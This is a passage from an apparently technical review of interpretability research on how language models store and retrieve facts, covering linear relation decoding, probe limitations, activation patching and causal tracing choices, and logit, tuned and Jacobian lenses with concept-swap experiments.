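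This theory weakens the contrast between "word statistics" and "a map". If distance shapes which names occur together, a model that learns those statistics well also learns something like a map. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

### Linear maps from a subject to its attribute

Most of the facts in this literature have a word as their answer, not a number like a latitude. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether one linear map per relation could take a subject's vector to the attribute, without training a probe on labelled examples.

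Let s be the vector at the subject's last token after some layer, and o the final vector at the last position. For a fixed relation, the rest of the model is a function F from s to o. Close to one subject s₀, a first-order approximation gives

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J, the Jacobian, lists how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Averaging J over eight subjects gives a matrix W, and averaging F(s₀) − Js₀ gives a constant b. The map for the relation is βWs + b. The factor β, 2.25 for GPT-J, is there because the averaged derivatives underestimate how far o moves.

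Hernandez and colleagues call a map faithful for a new subject if its top-ranked token is the same as the model's. They also used the map in reverse to try to change the model's answer to a different attribute, whose final vector is o′. They added W†(o′ − o) to s, where W† is an approximate inverse of W, and checked whether the model then gave the new attribute.

| Relation (GPT-J) | Faithful | Successful edits |
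|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Person to sport | 76% | 94% |
| City to country | 44% | 89% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

They report that the method works for a majority of subjects in 48% of their 47 relations, which include grammar and stereotypes as well as facts. Their individual results suggest that the 48% reflects a stricter threshold than a majority, since 22 of the 46 relations they list were above 60% and 31 were above half. The relation linking Paris to its country was below half.

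The worst cases are mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J gave the correct chief executive for 69 companies, so the information was in the model, but no linear method tested exceeded 6%. The paper suggests that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for fathers. They argue that it depends largely on what information is most prominent when the model reads the subject's name. They gave the model only the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with each name, and measured how highly a linear readout ranked the answer to each relation. Although the prompt never mentioned the relation, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness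 across 28 relations. The correlation is based on few relations and fails at the extremes. For example, a map can be faithful about the gender of a name merely because there are only two answers.

The scoring also has a flaw, because it checks only the first token of the answer. When OLMo named a person's university, the first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can reproduce that token without recovering where the person studied.

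A map's failure to recover an attribute is weak evidence that the attribute is missing. Hernandez and colleagues reported no linear encoding of the attribute's output embedding, which is its row in the unembedding matrix. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to recover that embedding, using many more examples, and tested them on new subjects. The probes' mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.56 for buildings. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

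Faithfulness also varies by layer. For the sport a person plays, it stayed high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then fell steeply. Hernandez and colleagues think the later layers remove information about the subject to make room for predicting the next token. When they changed the prompt so that the sport was the next token after the name, faithfulness no longer fell.

### From "decodable here" to "stored here"

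The inference that people are tempted to draw from such results has several steps:

1. A probe at this site predicts the attribute for subjects it never trained on.
2. Therefore the vector at this site contains the attribute.
3. The attribute is there because the model has recalled the fact.
4. Later layers read it from this site when the model answers.
5. Therefore the model keeps the fact at this site.

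The experiment shows only that the probe can predict the attribute from the vector. The vector may not contain the attribute itself, because the probe could supply part of the fact. For example, a probe for the latitudes of towns could learn to map each country's direction to a latitude. The vector would then encode only the country, and the probe would add the latitude. Holding out Lyon from training does not prevent this, because the probe learns where France is from other French towns.

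The vector may also predict the attribute even if the model has not recalled anything. Hernandez and colleagues selected a setting in GPT-J for predicting which gender a first name suggests, and it used the token embedding, before any layer had run. Barenholtz found that the name vectors of places farther east were closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while those of places farther west were closer to those of American university names. A probe for longitude can exploit such associations, and its accuracy alone would not show whether it had.

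A model may recall a fact without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task doesn't require. *Decodability is Not Causality* measures this more directly for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

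Probes can sometimes decode the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate, and the probe recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues led GPT-J to complete "The capital city of England is" with "Oslo" by repeating the falsehood earlier in the prompt. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while their linear map, applied to the subject's last mention, did so 54% of the time.

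A site can also affect a model's answer when a probe can barely read the relevant information there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such sites in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the object sites, but those sites had no effect on the answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical proposal by Harding that a system represents something only if it uses information about that thing to perform its task. A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information this way.

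The best reply from researchers who use probes is that they have other evidence too. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for MLP neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes, and found some that tracked place or time closely. They then fixed one of these neurons in Llama-2-7B at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which changed both the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a geographic task.

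Hernandez and colleagues have stronger evidence that a probe did not learn the facts from its labels, because they computed their maps from the model's own derivatives. The maps did badly when applied to the token embeddings, which suggests that the early layers add information that was not in the name. Edits made with the maps also worked, even for most cities and their countries. Editing is not always this effective. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could decode a concept's parent category in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B, editing along the decoded directions often had little effect on the output.

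These replies are persuasive evidence that the model uses the decoded information, because they add interventions to the decoding, as activation patching does, but they are less persuasive about where the information is stored. The derivatives that make up W are taken through every later layer, so W may itself contain associations that the model has yet to apply. For cities and countries, Hernandez and colleagues read and edited the vector after layer 2 of GPT-J's 28 layers. They describe the edited vector as an approximation of another subject's vector. An edit that turns France into Italy may therefore have replaced the country in the vector, or only the city, whose country later layers look up.

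## Which positions and layers the answer depends on

Activation patching can test whether a model uses what a site contains. For facts, the usual procedure compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The researcher saves every vector in the stream and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher spoils the subject, either by adding random noise to the embeddings of its tokens or by substituting another subject, and notes the probability of "Seattle" again.
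3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt, but at one site the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and that restoring the vector at "le" after layer 15 brings it back to 0.35. Then

total effect = clean − corrupted = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

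indirect effect of the site = restored − corrupted = 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30

The site recovers 0.30 of a possible 0.55, or about 55%. Repeating the patched run for all 480 sites gives a map of how much each one recovers. These indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect, because neighbouring sites carry much of the same information. For example, a clean vector after layer 15 makes the vector after layer 16 nearly clean as well.

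The method restores one position at a time because restoring all of them would be uninformative. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports a test on SmolLM2-135M, a small model, with the prompts "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". At every layer tried, replacing the second prompt's whole residual stream with the first's made the model output "Canberra". The architecture practically guarantees this result, since the later layers compute only from the residual stream.

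The corrupted prompt determines which information the map traces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian finds the parts that track the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds the parts that select the attribute.

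### The 2022 experiment

Meng and colleagues called their version of this procedure causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL with 1,000 factual statements, corrupting each subject with Gaussian noise that had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The corruption reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the average total effect).

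Two regions of the map stood out. The late site was at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. Its importance is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from the final vector at that position, so restoring that vector must restore the answer completely. The early site was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the single vector there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. The architecture did not require the effect at that token to be so large.

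They also restored only what the MLPs or the attention heads had added, leaving the rest of the vector corrupted. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. This fits the idea that MLPs supply information about the subject and attention later carries it to the last token.

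Meng and colleagues partly answered whether the early site holds the city or only the name that later layers use to look it up. They restored the clean vector at a given layer but held all the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values, so that later MLPs could not respond to the restored vector. Restoring the vector then lost its effect at the lowest layers but kept most of it at higher layers. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such transition. The low layers therefore seem to hold something that the middle MLPs still have to process, and the higher layers the result.

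However, some of the effect lost in this test may come from damage by the corrupted MLP outputs. Holding an MLP output to its corrupted value adds that corrupted output to the stream, and a vector restored at layer 3 receives many more of these additions than one restored at layer 30.

From these maps, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token. They then tested this by editing MLP weights. The tracing showed how far restoring the activations at a site is enough to recover the answer, but not whether the model needs that site.

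### How the map changes with the method

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with different choices at each step. They built 145 pairs of prompts with matching subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, to compare adding noise with swapping the subject on the same facts.

With noise, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16. With a swapped subject, the peak was no longer salient. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. (The model answered only 49% of these prompts correctly, which may have weakened both maps, but it cannot explain the difference between them.)

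Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model beyond hiding the subject, because the model was never trained on noisy embeddings. Their best evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. After a swap, they attended to the other name instead. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovered the whole effect under the swap but only about half of it under noise, so some of the noise must have affected the answer by another route.

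Part of the gap may also come from the two corruptions hiding different information. If the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the subject is still a famous landmark in a European capital. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that patching between Angela Merkel and Joe Biden won't find components that respond the same way to both leaders, such as any that make the answer a country. Noise can hide the type of subject along with its identity, so the larger peak may include the recovery of more general information. The swap is therefore the better test for locating Paris in particular.

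The researcher must also choose how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than in the 2022 experiment, the model can sometimes recover the right answer by itself. Even so, Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the maps made with noise as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did.

#### Probability or logit difference

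The 2022 experiment measured the probability of the right answer. The main alternative uses logits, the scores that the unembedding gives to tokens before the softmax, and subtracts the logit of the wrong answer from that of the right one. For the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, this is

logit difference = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

Components add to the stream, and the logits are almost a linear function of the final stream vector, so a component changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the starting point. Its effect on probability, however, depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7% but raises 30% to 76%. A map based on probability can therefore make a site look decisive just because it raised the logit of an answer that was already fairly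 likely.

Zhang and Nanda found that this changes which positions seem to matter. They summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token stands out partly because of the metric used. It dominates under both the swap and noise when the effect is measured by probability. With logit difference, it is only slightly ahead under the swap, and the middle tokens have a larger total under noise.

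Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. The logit difference has no such floor, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend it. However, a patch that damages the model in general may lower the logit of "Rome" and look like a recovery of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics.

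#### One layer or several

A single MLP adds little to the stream, so Meng and colleagues restored a window of neighbouring layers when they traced MLPs and attention. Their figure of 6.6 points is the joint effect of such a window. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, using noise and probability as in the original experiment, they found a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

They then compared the effect of restoring each window with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers separately. Windows of three, five and ten layers had peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Other combinations of metric and corruption usually gave a gap of at least 20%. Restoring several layers together may keep corrupted outputs from entering between them, or the layers may produce an effect together that none can produce alone. Measuring the effect as a probability also widens the gap whenever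 several small increases in a logit push the answer past the steep part of the softmax. A peak from a window is evidence about a group of layers and doesn't identify the middle layer as the place of recall.

#### Restoring or destroying

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, running the clean prompt and replacing one site's vector with a corrupted one. This tests whether the answer depends on the site's clean contents, whereas restoring them in a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to recover the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two results can differ for the same circuit.

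Suppose two attention heads both carry "Seattle" to the last position, and either would be enough. Restoring either head recovers the answer, but destroying only one doesn't change the answer because the other still works, so an experiment that only destroyed one head at a time would miss both.

The opposite happens when a model needs two things together. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If both words are corrupted, restoring only the head's output does not bring "Prize" back, because the neuron still receives a corrupted "Peace", but destroying the head's output in an intact run does prevent the model from answering "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, although the model could not have computed that output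 without the head.

When a researcher restores the residual stream vector at "le" after layer 15, that vector also carries the results of every clean layer below, so a strong effect there does not imply that layer 15 did anything important.

In real models, destroying a component often has a smaller effect than expected because other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components offset about 70% of the effect. The remaining 30% is usually enough to detect the original component, but ranking components by this test will underestimate those that have backups.

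### What holds in newer models

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used a different test on two models with a conventional residual stream, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's vector after a given layer into all higher layers at the same position, so that no later layer could develop it further, and found the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Across 2,000 facts per model, that layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

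The answer may still be incomplete in the subject's vector after five layers, since layers at other positions could do part of the lookup. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors above this layer with another subject's, the model failed on more than 99% of the facts. When they kept the right vector above the layer but used the other subject's vectors below it, the model still failed on 44.5% of facts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. So for many facts, later positions must also read from the subject at lower layers, and no single layer at the subject's position is enough.

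#### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion models offer a stronger test of whether the early site is general. They learn to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, and generate an answer by replacing masks over several steps. The vector at "le" can therefore depend on the words that follow it, so the model has less need to compute many facts about the Space Needle before processing the question.

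Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA and Dream, two such models, alongside LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, ordinary models of similar size. To compare models with different total effects, they expressed each indirect effect as a percentage of the total effect for that fact:

100 × (restored − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers, and a late site where the answer appears, mainly in attention. LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the pattern.

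The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out. Tracing tends to give sharper peaks for facts that a model is confident about, so Park and Jo also compared the models on facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. The difference remained in every group, which suggests that recall is more distributed in the diffusion models.

Park and Jo used noise, probability and windows of layers, so Zhang and Nanda's objections apply to the size and sharpness of the peaks. They apply less to the peaks' location, because two other methods gave the same location. One multiplied activations by their gradients to estimate each site's influence, and the other disabled MLPs instead of restoring them.

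#### Models with many experts

Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The search then has to cover experts as well as layers, because restoring a layer's combined output doesn't show which experts mattered.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied factual recall in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They corrupted the subject of each fact with noise and measured the logit difference. For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested the choice on 128 others.

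In Qwen3, the chosen layer was 44 of 48. Restoring its whole expert output at the last position raised the logit difference by 0.901. Restoring only the contribution of expert 69 raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much, which was 0.400 more than the average for the other active experts. The contribution had to come from the right fact, since the same expert's contribution from a different fact lowered the logit difference by 0.032. Even with the right fact, restoring this expert's contribution never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

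Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the chosen expert contributed only 0.099 and did worse than the other active experts. The pair of experts the router selected did better than random pairs by 0.303, so the effect in this layer came from the pair. The two models differ in too many ways, including training data and the number of experts, to tell which difference is responsible.

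Lu and colleagues patched experts only at the last position, so their results add detail about the late site but do not show whether mixture-of-experts models also have an early site. The results also do not show that expert 69 stores facts, since an expert so close to the output could be strengthening an answer that attention has already moved to the last position.

#### Models with several streams

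Models with hyper-connections keep several parallel streams, so a position and a layer no longer identify a single vector. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind with four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They patched each stream separately between prompts that differed in one word. Streams 0 and 2 were more sensitive to the change than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 remained sensitive well into the middle layers.

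They also set two streams to zero at a layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 repaired 80.6% on average and restoring stream 2 repaired 74.8%, so either could largely compensate for the loss of the other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82.4% but restoring stream 1 repaired only 66.6%, although the two streams' vectors had similar geometry by a standard measure. Later layers evidently don't always use streams with similar contents equally.

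This is evidence about next-token prediction in general more than about facts. The model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 facts, so Peng and colleagues measured the change in the whole distribution of predicted tokens instead of tracking right answers. Zeroing a stream can also do damage unrelated to the information in it, as zeroing massive activations does in ordinary models. Still, streams 0 and 2 were redundant, and if a larger model with parallel streams has similar redundancy, destroying only one stream could make a position that matters for a fact look irrelevant.

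### Computed at the site or copied there

A strong effect at the last position shows that the answer passes through that position, but the model may have computed the answer elsewhere and copied it there. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *Arithmetic in the Wild* for questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" in Llama-3.1-8B.

From about layer 18 onward, patching the whole vector at the last position transferred the answer from one question to another. To find out whether the model had computed the answer at that position, the researchers patched it at earlier layers. At layer 15, they took the vector from "two days after Monday" and put it into "five days after Thursday". If the vector had held the finished answer, the model should have output "Wednesday". In 81% of such cases, the model instead combined the number from the first question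 with the day from the second, which here gives "Saturday", two days after Thursday. So at layer 15 the last position had received the number but not yet the day.

Patching at the day's position worked until about layer 17, which suggests that attention copies the day to the last position around layer 18. Both inputs therefore reach the last position separately, and the model combines them there. Feucht and colleagues then traced this step to the MLP of layer 18 by patching smaller subspaces of the vector.

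The design used for adding days also works for recalling a stored fact, although the tasks differ, because the two prompts differ in two ways and the model should answer differently depending on what the vector holds. For example, researchers could copy the last position's vector from "The Eiffel Tower is located in the country of" into "The Space Needle is located in the city of". If the vector holds the finished answer, the model should say "France". If it holds only the relation, the model should say "United States", and if it holds only the subject, "Paris". The usual experiment swaps the subject and keeps the relation, so it can't distinguish a vector that holds the subject from one that holds the answer, since either would make the model say "Paris".

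### Recall and guesswork

A model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model might complete with "Sweden" because it recalls facts about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. Selecting prompts by whether the answer is correct mixes these cases.

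They found that GPT-2 XL probably relied on shortcuts of this kind for 510 of the 1,209 facts it answers correctly in CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset. They also judged 365 of the facts too obscure for the model to have memorised, based on the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page.

To see whether this affects tracing, they built separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

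| Type of prediction | How they identified it | Where restoring MLP outputs mattered most in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct and stable across paraphrases, about a well-known subject, with no obvious shortcut | Last subject token, middle layers |
| Shortcut | Stable across paraphrases, but about an invented person | No decisive site |
| Guess | An answer of the right type that changed with the wording | Last token, late layers |
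| Ordinary text | A Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number | Last token, late layers |

Only examples of exact recall had the familiar peak at the last subject token. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average map also had the peak, even though two thirds of the examples came from groups without it. A pattern in an average over a thousand facts can therefore come from only a minority of them. Results from the Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

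In one way this strengthens Meng and colleagues' case, since the early site appears where a model has most likely memorised something and disappears where it can't have. It also limits what a map can establish about any particular fact, because the model may be guessing it.

The sorting is imperfect, however. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts escaped their filters. Confidence is a more serious problem. Their exact-recall examples generally had higher probabilities, and within each group the maps differed between high- and low-probability predictions. Since Park and Jo also report sharper peaks for confident answers, some of the contrast between recall and guesswork may reflect confidence alone. Comparing recalled and guessed answers of equal probability would show how much.

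## Reading the stream as words

A lens turns the vector at a site into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A researcher could apply one to "le" after layer 15 and find "Seattle" near the top without having trained anything on cities. A probe can also show what a site holds, but only for an attribute the researcher chose in advance. Patching can show that an answer depends on a site, but not what the site holds. The reliability of a lens's ranking depends on how the lens converts the vector into words.

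### The logit lens, the tuned lens and Patchscopes

A model ends its computation by normalising the final vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, U. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same to a vector h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

The logit lens needs no training, and it is reasonable to try because the residual stream is additive. If an MLP at layer 15 adds a vector along the row of U for "Seattle", that vector stays in the stream, and the lens can detect it at later layers. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the lens assumes a concept in the middle of the model already lies along the direction it will have at the output. A model could instead store Seattle along a different direction at layer 15 and convert it later, and the lens would give unrelated words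 until the conversion. The same paper cites findings that the lens is biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers, and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens, from 2023, first passes the vector through a map fitted separately for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b on ordinary text until the result matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. This handles directions that change from layer to layer, but it also trains the lens to predict the output whether or not the model has computed it by that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that the model answers with "red" after the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from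 38% of the way through the layers onward, displacing "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers, and below 58% it gave fragments such as "vah".

In the early layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its bias b, which is the same for every input. In later layers, the matrix A can learn associations from its training text. If a tuned lens gives "Seattle" at layer 10, the link from the building to the city may therefore come from the lens rather than the model, as can happen with a trained probe.

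Patchscopes (2024) uses the model to decode its own vectors. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) summarises the method as patching a vector into another prompt. For example, a researcher could save the vector at "le" after layer 15, substitute it for the vector at "x" in a second prompt that asks for a description of "x", and let the model write. The result can be a whole phrase, which a ranking of tokens can't give.

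The method assumes that the vector means the same thing in the second run as in the first. A worse problem for localisation is that the second run keeps computing. If the saved vector holds only the identity of the building, the remaining layers can still look up its city, and the model will write "a tower in Seattle" even though the vector never contained Seattle. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that methods that produce free text are more prone to confabulation, meaning descriptions with no basis in the vector.

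### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that represent what a model could say at some later point, not just what it is about to say. A very small change to the vector at position t after layer ℓ passes through the later layers and can alter the final vectors at position t and later positions. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that Hernandez and colleagues used for their relation maps, describes these changes.

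The Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects whatever that prompt happens to do with the information. They therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one d × d matrix per layer, and the readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the derivatives were taken at the second-to-last layer, which made the readings slightly cleaner. The row of UJ(ℓ) for a token is that token's J-lens vector. For "France", this is the direction that most increases the score of "France" at the current or later positions, on average over ordinary text. The relation maps are also averages of derivatives, but over examples of a single relation.

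Derivatives and the tuned lens's fitted map are both linear approximations of the same layers, so it is not obvious why derivatives should work better. Neel Nanda discusses this question in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that a fitted map captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including what later layers will work out from it. A very small change to the vector doesn't trigger that further computation, so the derivative mostly reflects what is already in the vector. This seems right for facts that need a specific lookup, but an association that the layers apply in nearly every context could still remain after averaging.

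Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most reliably in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts, which take two steps of recall. The tuned lens came last, but the order reversed when the task was to predict the model's next token.

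#### Swapping two words

The J-lens vectors can also change what the stream holds. To exchange a source word s for a target word t, put their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of the two vectors in h, and σ exchanges those two amounts. Take a stream with three coordinates, with France along (1, 0, 0) and China along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector h = (4.6, 0.8, 7) contains 4 units of France and 1 of China, plus 7 units of something else. After the swap it contains 1 unit of France and 4 of China:

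h′ = 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (3.4, 3.2, 7)

Plain dot products would have given 4.6 and 3.4 as the amounts, because the two directions overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap. The component perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

### Changing an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed the word "spider" before the model answered, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, it answered "6".

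They repeated this on 50 two-hop factual prompts, choosing each new intermediate at random from the same category. The answer matching the new intermediate became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps covered every token position and a range of layers, so they test which directions matter but provide little evidence about which position matters.

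In Sonnet 4.5, swapping an intermediate, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping an answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has the answer. If the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the answers directly, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

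This result did not carry over to an open model. Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and found that, on two-hop facts, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediates. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, in which case the model can add the two without a separate second step. That is a charitable reading of a failed replication, but the lens was not simply broken, since the group did reproduce the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors. They could not reproduce the results on poetry or arithmetic, which they attribute to possible mistakes of their own or to a weaker model.

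The original evidence on arithmetic is strong. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at about 71% of depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only at the end. Gurnee and colleagues then checked this without using the lens, by patching in average differences between prompts with different intermediate values. Each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

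### How much of the vector the words account for

At a typical site in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the stream's variance. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by approximating each residual stream vector as a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors. This sum is the word-like part of the stream vector.

They did the same for individual concepts. To get a vector for a concept, they recorded the stream just before Sonnet 4.5 answered a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The word-like part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

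The researchers swapped each part separately to see which one the model uses. In one task, the model chooses an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The other task used 90 two-hop prompts. For each intermediate, they averaged a vector from other prompts that implied the same intermediate.

| What they swapped | New item among the top five when naming a choice | New answer first on two-hop facts |
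|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The word-like part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word-like part held at its original values | No effect | 6% |

The results for naming a choice are less surprising than they look, because J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that affect what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled all the changes in that task to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling gives it roughly four times its normal weight relative to the rest.

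The two-hop column is better evidence because the model never outputs the swapped concept there. The last row suggests that even the 28% arose mostly because later layers converted the remaining part back into words. A small part of the vector can therefore decide the answer, while the directions with the most variance can be nearly irrelevant to it.

### One swap, several facts

In the prompts closest to the Paris example, Gurnee and colleagues asked for different facts about France and made the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the answer for the currency changed to the yuan.

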